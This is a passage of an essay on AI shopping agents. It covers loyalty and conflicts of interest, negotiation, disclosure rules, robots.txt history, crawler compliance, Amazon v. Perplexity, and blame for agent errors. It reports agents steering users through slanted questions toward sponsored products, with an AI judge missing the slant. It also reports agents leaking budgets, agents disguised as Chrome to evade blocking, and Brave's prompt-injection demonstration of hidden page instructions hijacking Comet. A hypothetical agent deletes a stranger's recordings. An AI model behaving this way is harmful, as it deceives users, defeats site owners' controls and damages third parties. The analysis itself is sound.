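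Li ran 40 such cases with simulated users. Neutral questions led to the sponsored product 40% of the time, and questions deliberately slanted in this way led to it 70% of the time. Merely telling the questioning model that the platform would benefit had no effect on the choices. The experiment was small and its users weren't real, but it shows that someone checking an agent can miss slanted questions. An AI judge examined 20 of the slanted cases and found every recommendation consistent with the user's answer. It noticed the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the important differences. The problem would also not have been visible in a log that recorded the recommendation but not the questions.

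### Agents that lose the argument

An agent with no hidden loyalties can still get its user a bad deal if the other side's agent is better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, the buyer and seller were evenly matched. Buyers using weaker models against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers using them received 7% to 14% less. Some buyer agents, told to keep their budget private unless necessary, revealed it when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

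An agent may reveal its user's budget even if it never states the figure. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) described a user in words to a buyer's agent and found that a seller could work out almost exactly how much the user was willing to pay from the way the agent talked. They argue that better instructions can't prevent this, because the agent needs to know about its user to shop well.

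Zhu and colleagues simulated deals using models that are now old, but Anthropic's marketplace for its employees used real belongings. Among items that sold in more than one of its four parallel markets, the stronger model on average got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Half of all items sold for $12 or less. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker one's results.

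Makers usually charge more for their stronger models, so they can profit from the difference between models. Charging more isn't necessarily disloyal, since better lawyers also cost more. But unlike clients, who know which lawyer they have hired, Anthropic's volunteers didn't know which model was acting for them. A maker that supplies both the buyer's and the seller's agent has a further conflict of interest, because its decisions about how hard its models bargain affect both sides.

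### What makers disclose about payments

In an August 2026 brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues found that no US rule specifically required agent makers to disclose conflicts of interest, and that there was no standard way to do so. Amazon's shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, can buy from other companies' websites as well as Amazon's. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives, or whether its profits and advertising deals affect the recommendations. The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of connections that could affect an endorsement's credibility, but it isn't clear how regulators will apply them to agents.

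OpenAI has put advertisements in ChatGPT. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports OpenAI's promise that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers, and describes Anthropic's product as free of advertisements. Forrester doubts that either policy will last. Conflicts of interest can also arise without advertisements. As *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) explains, a shopping site that takes a share of the price earns more when people buy a more expensive version of the same product. A company could therefore truthfully say that no advertiser had influenced its agent and still profit when the agent recommends expensive products.

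Better disclosure might not change much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, having secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did, and only 22% of that group noticed any bias. Warning people beforehand and labelling the sponsored books reduced the figure to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. These people still made the final choice themselves, whereas someone whose agent chooses for them may not even see a label.

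### What a duty of loyalty would require

Because disclosure isn't enough, Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to give makers and deployers a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. The duty would apply to the companies, since software has no money to pay compensation. The companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, and could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. A company would break this rule if its agent booked an affiliated hotel without mentioning a cheaper, better-reviewed one.

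Companies also couldn't secretly profit from what they learned while acting for the user. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's confidential information is disloyal even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, the company behind a shopping agent would need users' informed consent before using their purchases for advertising or to train its models. It would also need their approval before the agent took some high-stakes actions, although this is the weakest of the safeguards because people often approve prompts without reading them.

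Such a duty would need a regulator. Users can't see most breaches, and each does them little harm, so few would sue. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft in August.

### Objections to the duty

Making agents loyal to their users could be expensive. Salvi and colleagues note that language models cost a lot to run and that usage is growing faster than revenue, which makes advertising attractive to companies. If the law banned payments from sellers, people who couldn't afford a subscription might end up with weaker agents, and results from Anthropic's marketplace suggest that this would cost them money. But the brief doesn't propose a ban. A maker could still earn a commission if it told the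 user and didn't base the recommendation on it. Some of the cost would remain, because commissions are worth less to a company that can't favor the sellers who pay them.

Critics could also say that a user's "interests" are too vague to enforce. Rosa might be better off with a cheap flight or a comfortable one, and Li could measure the harm from slanted questions only by inventing the users' preferences. In the e-book experiment, people the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points.

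A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by testing whether the agent would have made the same choice if nobody had paid its maker. It could run the same request many times with and without the payment and look for a difference. The test wouldn't require anyone to decide which flight was best for Rosa. However, it would miss an agent that served her badly for some other reason, such as a tendency to pick the flight in the top row.

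A maker also has legitimate duties to other people. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to the people they act for, but only within the law. If Rosa told her agent to forge a medical certificate to get a refund, the agent could refuse without being disloyal, just as a lawyer could refuse to forge evidence for a client.

A refusal is harder to judge when the user's request is lawful but unwelcome to someone else. Suppose Rosa asks her agent to compare fares on a website whose owner doesn't want automated visitors, and the agent declines. Its maker may be respecting the owner's wishes, or it may be protecting a deal with a rival site. Rosa would see the same refusal either way, so a loyal maker should tell her the reason.

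## What rules did early web robots follow toward other people's sites?

Since 1994, website owners have had a standard way to tell automated visitors to stay away. It grew out of complaints about web robots, also called spiders or crawlers, which fetch a page, follow its links, and repeat the process on the linked pages. Search engines build their indexes this way. The first robots appeared in 1993, and the owners of the sites they visited were third parties who had not agreed to the visits.

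### Overloaded servers

Early complaints about robots were minor. In July 1993, Putz, in *WWW robots should be identified*, asked anyone running a robot to publish its network address so that he could separate its visits from other traffic in his server's statistics. More serious problems soon followed. According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some robots swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, and others requested voting pages, where fetching an address could have real effects.

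Martijn Koster ran a web server at the company Nexor. Bingley, a trade journalist who interviewed him in about 1996, reports that a robot went through his site so fast that it crashed the machine. "That annoyed me sufficiently that I decided to do something about it," Koster said. Servers were easy to overload. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) describes a test in which 20 simulated simultaneous requests made his server very slow within minutes. Another robot crashed it after 170 requests in a row.

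Koster (1994), in *Important*, posted his proposal to a mailing list for web developers in February 1994. He asked them not to argue about whether robots were good or bad, since robots would never go away. Robot authors and other interested people discussed the details on a separate mailing list and reached a consensus on 30 June. Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, wrote that most robots in operation already followed the standard or would do so soon. No official body had approved the standard, and nobody enforced it.

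### How robots.txt works

The owner puts a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site, where robots look for it. A robot can learn the site's whole policy from this one file. The file consists of groups of lines, each starting with "User-agent" lines that name one or more robots. An asterisk stands for every robot that has no group of its own. "Allow" and "Disallow" lines then give the beginnings of the addresses that those robots should or shouldn't fetch. The 1994 version had only "Disallow". Koster added "Allow" in a new specification two years later (Koster, 1996, *RFC, draft 1*).

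Suppose a record shop has this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
Disallow: /stock/
Allow: /stock/cds/

User-agent: PriceBot
Disallow: /stock/rare/
```

Two robots visit the shop. PriceBot compares prices, and IndexBot works for a search engine. Under the current rules, each robot looks for a group of lines under its own name and uses the asterisk group if there isn't one. It then compares the address it wants with every line in that group, starting from the first character, and obeys the longest line that matches. If an "Allow" and a "Disallow" line are equivalent, the robot follows the "Allow" line. If no line matches, the robot may fetch the page.

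| Page | May IndexBot fetch it? | May PriceBot fetch it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| /about | Yes, no line matches | Yes, no line matches |
| /stock/vinyl/abba | No, /stock/ matches | Yes, no line matches |
| /stock/cds/u2 | Yes, /stock/cds/ (11 characters) is longer than /stock/ (7) | Yes, no line matches |
| /stock/rare/u2 | No, /stock/ matches | No, /stock/rare/ matches |
| /checkout/pay | No, /checkout/ matches | Yes, no line matches |

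The shop's owner probably didn't mean to let PriceBot into the checkout. PriceBot has its own group, so it ignores the general one, and the owner should have repeated the checkout line in PriceBot's group. If PriceBot caused trouble at the checkout, it would be hard to blame its operator for not following a rule that the file didn't apply to PriceBot.

### What robot operators owed to site owners

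The file covers only which pages a robot may fetch. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) also asked operators to consider whether they needed a robot at all, since someone else might already have collected the data. Those who went ahead were to give the robot a name, such as "NottinghamRobot/1.0", send their own email address with each request, and announce the robot publicly before running it so that site owners would recognise it.

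Robots were also supposed to request pages slowly. Koster considered one page a minute much better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still, asking "what's the rush, it's only a program". He suggested switching between servers so that no single site bore the whole load. By 1996 the accepted practice was to wait at least 30 seconds between requests to a server.

Koster's most demanding rule was that operators run their robots only when they were present and stay logged in so that people could reach them. If a robot upset people while its operator was on holiday, nobody else could fix it. Operators were also to keep logs and build in commands to pause the robot or make it skip a site. If a site owner objected, the operator was to keep the robot away and not lecture the owner about the operator's worthy cause.

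Fetching pages slowly, and only while the operator was present, could take months. A robot run by David Eichmann, a software engineering researcher in Houston, found about 36,000 web pages in February 1994. Fetching them at one a minute would take 25 days nonstop, or 75 days if the robot ran only during its operator's eight-hour workday. Koster thought that such a slow run showed robots were the wrong tool for the job, and did not justify leaving them unattended.

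Operators were expected to publish what they collected and tell site owners about broken links, in return for using other people's computers. Koster criticised one robot that had fetched the same 100 or so pages three times in four days and whose operator never published the results.

It was fair to hold these operators accountable because they had usually written the robot themselves. They knew how it worked and could watch and stop it. Koster worried about robots run by people who hadn't written them. The Fish Search, an addition to the Mosaic browser, followed links for its user and could pass the user's search terms to any search form it found. A search for "Ford and garage" might be sent to a database of 17th-century literature without the user knowing. The author also couldn't fix a fault in every copy, because not everyone would install the new version. Koster thought nobody should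 distribute such robots to ordinary users, and helped persuade some authors to cancel their releases.

Eichmann, in *Ethical Web Agents*, accepted that people would use web agents anyway and set out duties for them. He distinguished agents that build a service for many people, such as a search index, from agents that act for one person. Both kinds should be identifiable and moderate the pace of their requests. An agent that builds a service should also share its results, keep them accurate and respect the limits set by site owners. An agent acting for one person should send suitable queries to suitable servers and prevent its user's requests from having unexpected consequences.

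Eichmann listed respect for site owners' limits only among his rules for services, and people still dispute whether robots.txt binds an agent acting for one person. He also wanted such an agent's activities to be traceable to its user. This works well if users wrote the agent or can at least control its pace. Otherwise, the site owner learns the name of someone who can't fix the problem, so the agent's maker needs to be traceable too.

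### Why robots obeyed without enforcement

In 1994 Eichmann knew of only twenty-odd robots. Their authors talked to one another on the mailing list, and Koster kept a public list of active robots, so anyone who behaved badly risked embarrassment in front of their peers. Eichmann compared this to Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose members kept order by pressuring offenders and their system administrators. He thought peer pressure and education had curbed the worst robots.

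The robots.txt standard was also easy to follow. *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (Koster, 1996) explained that site owners could write the file in any text editor without changing their server software, and that robot authors found the format easy to process. The file could also warn robots away from pages that a program generated endlessly, each linking to another one level down, where they could otherwise get trapped.

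Search engines and site owners also needed each other, because the engines wanted pages to index and most owners wanted people to find their sites. An owner could check the server's log to see whether a robot had obeyed, whereas P3P gave users no way to check whether a company's privacy statement was true. Checking the log worked only if the robot gave its real name, which is why both Koster's guidelines and Eichmann's stressed identification.

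The robots of the mid-1990s gave up little by obeying robots.txt, however. Koster told Bingley that fewer than 5% of sites had the file, and that some owners had no idea what it was for. One file read, "Who are you? Why do you keep asking for this file?" eWeek later reported that many robots ignored the file, which it compared to a "no entry" sign in an open doorway. Koster had expected that some robots would misbehave as the web grew.

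### What the 2022 standard settled

*A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996) was a draft formal specification of the robots exclusion protocol, due to expire in June 1997. More than two decades later, Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted that the protocol had never become an official internet standard and that developers had interpreted it somewhat differently. With the record shop's file, for example, a robot that obeyed the first matching line would stop at "Disallow: /stock/" and never fetch the CD pages, while one that obeyed the longest matching line would fetch them.

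In September 2022, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued an official version of the protocol as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. It requires robots to follow the rule with the longest matching path and to combine groups of rules that name the same robot. It also recommends against normally using a saved copy of a site's robots.txt file for more than 24 hours.

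If a robot requests the file and the server answers that it is unavailable, the robot may fetch anything. If the server is failing, the robot must assume that the whole site is off limits, although after a long time, such as 30 days, it may treat the file as unavailable. This distinction is sensible because otherwise a robot that had just overloaded a server could take the missing file as permission to continue.

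Koster and colleagues also state that "these rules are not a form of access authorization". A "Disallow" line is a request to stay out, which a robot can ignore. Anyone can read the file, so listing a private folder reveals its location. Owners who need to keep visitors out need a real security measure, such as a password. The lack of enforcement doesn't excuse an operator who reads a clear request, ignores it and overloads the site.

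### Do AI companies' crawlers comply?

AI companies use robots to collect text for training models and to find pages that help answer users' questions. Site owners have long let search engines index their pages in return for visitors, but this exchange works less well with AI companies, because someone who gets a full answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from.

In 2025 researchers at Duke University ran controlled experiments with robots.txt files on the university's websites for 40 days and observed 130 robots that identified themselves. The robots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including the crawlers behind AI search services, rarely checked the file. One university's sites may not be typical. Robots that hide their identity are much harder to assess and may well be the least likely to comply.

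The internet company Cloudflare ran a more direct test that year. It set up new websites, used robots.txt to ban all robots, and asked the AI search service Perplexity about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser when sites blocked it, and reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT had read the file and stopped. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that it fetched pages in response to users' questions. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking robots, so it had an interest in the result, but Eichmann had predicted in 1994 that agents would be so valuable that people would use them even if they had to imitate human visitors to avoid detection.

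### Preferences about AI

Robots.txt has no rule for allowing search engines while refusing to let AI companies train models on a site's pages. Owners can ban particular robots, but they have to know the names, and one robot may collect pages for several purposes. The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, to give owners a better way to state what they allow. The group started work in January 2025 and had until the end of August to finish two specifications (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, 2025).

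One specification defines the uses of a page that an owner can allow or refuse. The other defines how to attach those preferences, either by sending them along with a page or by adding lines to robots.txt. The record shop's owner could add two lines to the general group, in the format proposed by Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*:

```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
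Content-Usage: /stock/cds/ train-ai=y
```

IndexBot's operator would know that the owner objects to AI training on the "about" page but allows it on the CD pages. The lines wouldn't apply to the checkout pages, because IndexBot may not fetch those. They wouldn't apply to PriceBot either, because it has its own group. PriceBot's operator would have to treat the owner's preference as unknown, and the drafts don't specify what to assume in that case. A new preference doesn't affect pages a robot has already collected until the robot fetches both the updated file and the page again.

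The group has struggled to agree on the uses themselves. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as "back to square one" that November, after its internal call for final approval had failed. The group set new deadlines for August 2026. By March, according to the minutes of an IETF (2026) meeting, it had removed many of the contentious terms. The August draft covered only AI training and search.

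In September, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) added a third category, "AI Use". It means giving a page to a model that generates text, images or other content, unless the user provided the page directly. If Rosa asks a chatbot about flights, it is AI Use when the chatbot finds an airline's page by itself, but not when she pastes the page's text into the chat. The group hasn't decided whether it is AI Use if she gives the chatbot a link. The search category covers services that direct people to the original pages, but not ones that summarise them.

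The draft carries a notice that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus. In early November, the group was still using its IETF-hosted mailing list to ask for proposals on unresolved issues and poll members about a possible meeting in February 2027. As of December 2026, the preferences are still a proposal. Even with a finished version, each company could decide whether to follow them unless a law or contract required it to, because Keller and Thomson leave enforcement outside the specification.

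## Can a website refuse an agent sent by a person?

Rosa may open an airline's website and compare its fares herself. If she sends her agent instead and the airline doesn't want agents on its site, she can argue that the agent is only her way of visiting. The airline can reply that it owns the computers and never agreed to deal with a program. Eichmann's rules for web agents left this question open.

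### Price comparison in 1995 and 2000

In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, an agent that looked up an album in nine online music shops and listed the prices. A third of the shops blocked it. Robert Guttman, Alexandros Moukas and Pattie Maes explained in a 1998 survey of shopping agents that these shops didn't want to compete on price alone, and that BargainFinder's users never saw the other services on their sites. About as many little-known shops as had blocked the agent asked Andersen Consulting to add them. The shops that blocked it seem to have been protecting their business rather than their computers, since anyone could still visit their sites and read the prices.

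The load on computers did matter in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, which reached a federal court in California in 2000. Bidder's Edge let people search more than 100 auction sites at once. To keep its listings current, its robots sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of all requests eBay received. eBay blocked 169 network addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept sending requests through other computers that hid their source.

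Judge Ronald Whyte found that eBay would probably win a claim for trespass to chattels, or interference with someone else's movable property. Bidder's Edge alone put only a small load on eBay, but Whyte reasoned that if the court allowed its robots, other companies would follow, and together they could slow the site down or crash it. He ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using robots on the site without eBay's written permission. In 2003 the Supreme Court of California made such claims harder to win by requiring evidence that unwanted messages had damaged a computer or impaired how it worked.

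Before the lawsuit, the companies had tried to agree on a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a Bidder's Edge customer asked for something, but Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings into its own database in advance.

### Crawling and fetching on request

A crawler collects pages before anyone has asked about them, as Bidder's Edge did. BargainFinder fetched prices only when a user asked for them, and AI assistants often work this way too. Fetching on request usually puts less load on a site. Suppose a record shop's site has 10,000 pages. A crawler that copies them daily makes 10,000 requests a day, regardless of demand. An assistant that gets 50 questions a day about the shop and reads four pages for each makes 200 requests. But if it gets 5,000 questions a day, it makes 20,000 requests, twice as many as the crawler.

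AI companies often use separate robots to collect training text and to open pages for users, so website owners can name each one in robots.txt. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot for training and ChatGPT-User for people using ChatGPT. Amazon had already banned GPTBot when it also banned ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler in November 2025, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

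By the end of 2025, the main companies had published different policies on fetching pages that users request. Anthropic said that its Claude-User robot obeyed robots.txt. Google and Perplexity said that their user-requested fetchers generally ignored it, and Meta said that its fetcher might. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User had obeyed the file in Cloudflare's test that August, but in December OpenAI changed its documentation to say that the rules might not apply because a user starts the request. A site owner who wants to keep out every agent therefore can't rely on the file.

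Perplexity could fairly say that users had requested the pages it read in that test, since Cloudflare's researchers had asked about them. The accusation that it disguised its robots was more serious. By Cloudflare's count, the disguised robots sent three to six million requests a day to the sites it serves. Perplexity attributed that traffic to BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for other firms' software, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. Outsiders couldn't check either figure. Even if Perplexity was right about whose traffic it was, a user's request doesn't explain why a robot would disguise itself.

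### How Comet shops on Amazon

Three months later, Amazon made a similar complaint in court about Comet, Perplexity's web browser. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The law firms Ropes & Gray and Wilson Sonsini describe how it shops:

1. The user, logged in to Amazon, asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
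3. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back an instruction, such as which link to click.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers steer the Assistant, but only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon.

The companies had clashed before. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by Retail Insight Network, a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders in 2024 through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon detected Comet in August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. In a letter of 31 October demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let Perplexity collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity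 said that Comet stored login details only on the user's device and called Amazon's demand "a threat to all internet users" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon sued Perplexity in early November. Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Comet used the same string as Chrome, and Perplexity refused to use one that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

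On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Users had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out, and Chesney held that the users' permission wasn't enough. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, the order also required Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected areas. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, suspended the order before it took effect.

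### Why the design decided the case

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on different social networks. With users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to promote itself. The court held Power liable despite that permission because it continued after Facebook told it to stop.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity. The three judges concluded that the users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and didn't decide whether Amazon's refusal overrode its customers' permission. The Supreme Court had already defined access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Assistant couldn't violate the CFAA either, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer,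 which means a person. The judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced" it was.

According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a user's address automatically. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers told the Assistant where to go, so Perplexity should be responsible for what the Assistant did. The judges accepted that the Assistant did more than collect data passively, but held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't by themselves amount to accessing Amazon's computers. In the earlier case, Power directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site, and the court simply assumed that Power had accessed it.

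| Software | What it did | What contacted the website | Did its maker access the site under the CFAA? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power Ventures (2016) | Sent promotional messages through users' accounts | Power's service | Yes, the court assumed so |
| BrandTotal's browser extension (2022) | Collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user | The user's browser | No |
| Comet's Assistant (2026) | Browsed and bought at the user's request | The user's browser | Probably not |
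| A shopping agent run from its maker's data centre | Browses and buys at the user's request | The maker's computers | Undecided |

Liability may depend on where the browser runs. With the design in the last row, Rosa could give the same instruction and get the same product, but the maker's own computers would be contacting Amazon, so a court might hold the maker liable. Calling the agent a tool doesn't settle who is using it either. Rosa chooses the goal and Perplexity's servers determine the clicks, so it would be reasonable to say Rosa and Perplexity use it together. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that the users operate it, and that the instructions from the servers didn't give Perplexity enough control to count as access.

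The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the law, its users might have been criminally liable for helping. The evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. They thought that users who had a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether it could be liable for other wrongs, or whether a maker with more control over its agent would itself count as accessing the site. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

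Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That evidence could be important because the ruling depends on what the servers did.

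Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent couldn't see people's passwords. Constantin notes that Amazon relied on contract law, not hacking law, in both disputes. Site owners have won on contract claims before. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that the company hiQ didn't breach the CFAA by collecting LinkedIn's public pages, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban.

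### The agent as the user's helper

The argument for letting the agent in runs roughly as follows:

1. Rosa may visit the shop and buy things there.
2. She may also get help with anything she may do herself, for example from a browser or a personal assistant.
3. An agent that uses her account on her instructions is that kind of help.
4. So a shop that admits Rosa shouldn't refuse her agent.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a former Mozilla employee, defends comparing AI agents to browsers. Engineers have long called a browser a "user agent" and held that it should put its user first, for instance by blocking ads or translating a page against the owner's wishes. Many executives have assistants to run tedious errands, and an AI agent could do much the same for other people. The ACLU (2026) told the appeals court that a broad reading of the CFAA would also discourage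 journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

But an agent can use Rosa's account for purposes that aren't hers. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, proposes that someone using another person's login has that person's authorisation only while acting as their agent. He compares the login to a house key. If Rosa gives a neighbour a key to feed her cat, the neighbour may not use it to search her desk. By this test, an agent may open Rosa's order history to reorder her coffee, but not to copy the history for its maker's advertising business. Given how many ways makers can profit from their agents, this is a better test than asking which computer contacted the site. It is also harder to apply, because the site's owner sees the page request but not its purpose.

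A shop can also dispute the claim that anyone allowed to enter may bring help. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that advertises the restaurant's meals and takes a cut, but it is less apt for a person who sends a friend to collect dinner. Muse and Comet are like the delivery app because one company offers the service to many people, but they are also like the friend because each purchase begins with one person's request.

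### The owner's right to set terms

Owners can argue:

1. They pay for the computers and may set conditions on their use.
2. Agents bring costs and risks that ordinary visitors don't.
3. Owners can manage those costs and risks only if they know which visitors are agents.
4. So agents should identify themselves, and leave if the owner refuses them.

Security is the best reason for treating agents differently. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page that an AI model then follows as if its user had written them. The browser company Brave demonstrated this on Comet. When a user asked the Assistant to summarise a Reddit page, hidden instructions there let an attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and read their Gmail messages. On a shopping site, such an attack might buy goods for the attacker or post fake reviews, which would harm other customers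 too. Educated Guesswork argues that ordinary browser flaws allow equally bad attacks, and doubts that this risk alone explains Amazon's lawsuit. The judges considered Amazon's evidence on this point limited.

Owners may also lose money. A guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), points out that online shops earn money from advertisements, product placement and persuading people to buy more. An agent can skip all of these. A person can ignore advertisements too, so lost income is a weak reason to call the agent an intruder, but it may be a good enough reason for a business to turn it away. BargainFinder's users could go to another music shop, but refusal does more harm when an owner has few rivals or when people have no other way to reach their own records.

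Since Alexa for Shopping buys from other companies' websites, Amazon ought to let those companies refuse it on the same terms.

### Must an agent identify itself?

Koster's 1993 guidelines called for every robot to give its name, and Amazon's terms now include much the same rule for agents. Website owners who can recognise an agent can limit how fast it works or ask its user to confirm an unusual order. If agents don't identify themselves, owners have to guess which visitors are agents, and may block human customers by mistake.

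Browser makers have some reason to resist identifying their agents. Educated Guesswork explains that many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so browsers have long imitated one another. Chrome's identification string includes the names of parts of Firefox and Safari. An agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, which Perplexity wanted to avoid.

That explains Perplexity's choice but doesn't fully justify it. If users are entitled to send agents, Perplexity could have identified the Assistant and argued openly for that right, though its users would have lost the service in the meantime. A duty to identify an agent seems easiest to justify when the agent logs in to an account or spends money, because a mistake there can harm other people. It is harder to justify when the agent reads a public page, because the owner mostly needs to know if requests are coming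 too fast. If owners used the information only to block every agent they recognised, makers would also have little reason to be honest.

### When the maker is not the one who entered

The Ninth Circuit's decision that users access Amazon helped Perplexity but left the company's users more exposed legally. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. According to HaystackID, Mike Masnick of Techdirt made the same point and recalled how the recording industry once pursued its own customers.

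A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely. Amazon lets its customers into their own accounts, and the Supreme Court has held that using permitted access for an improper purpose doesn't breach the part of the CFAA on exceeding authorisation. Contract claims are more plausible. When Amazon blocked Muse, customers saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. Contract law determines whether such terms bind someone who never read them, but a shop can also close the customer's account.

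Suppose Rosa asks Comet, Perplexity's agent, to buy a kettle on Amazon. She knows that she is using an agent, but probably not that it identifies itself as Chrome or that Amazon has told Perplexity to keep it away. Perplexity knows both, and only Perplexity can change how Comet identifies itself, so it would be unfair to hold Rosa responsible for the false identification. If a notice on the screen tells her that Amazon doesn't accept the agent, it is fair to expect her to buy the kettle herself or go to another shop. It isn't fair to expect this if the agent closes the notice before she sees it.

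## Can it happen that nobody is to blame for what an agent did?

Rosa may not have known how Comet identified itself to Amazon, but Perplexity did, so somebody could fairly answer for it. But sometimes neither the user nor the maker knows what an agent is about to do. Suppose Rosa asks her agent to remove old drafts and duplicates from her choir's shared online folder. Daniel, a pianist she has never met, keeps his recordings there under names like "take3" and "take3b". The agent mistakes them for duplicates and deletes them, and Daniel has no other copies.

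Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that harms of this kind can leave nobody to blame. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. Some machines learn while they work, so neither their makers nor their users can fully control or predict what they do.
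3. These machines will therefore do some harm that nobody could have controlled or predicted.
4. So nobody is to blame for that harm.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. Society could avoid it by giving up such machines, but he thought that unrealistic.

### Did anyone control the deletion?

The first premise rests on how people usually assign responsibility for machines. We hold a candle's owner responsible if the candle burns normally and the owner sets the house on fire with it, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that this is because a device's instructions, which for a candle are common knowledge, give the user control by making clear what the device will do. Rosa's case falls between the two. Her agent removed files that looked like duplicates, as she had asked, but she had not been told which files would look like duplicates to it.

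Matthias requires a responsible person to know the particular facts about their action, and Rosa didn't know whose recordings they were. But she knew that other people used the folder. She could have asked for a list before the agent deleted anything, or told it to delete only what she had made herself. We don't usually excuse people for not knowing something they could have found out in a minute. Some philosophers doubt that mere carelessness deserves blame, but that doubt applies equally to someone who leaves a gate open and lets a neighbour's dog escape.

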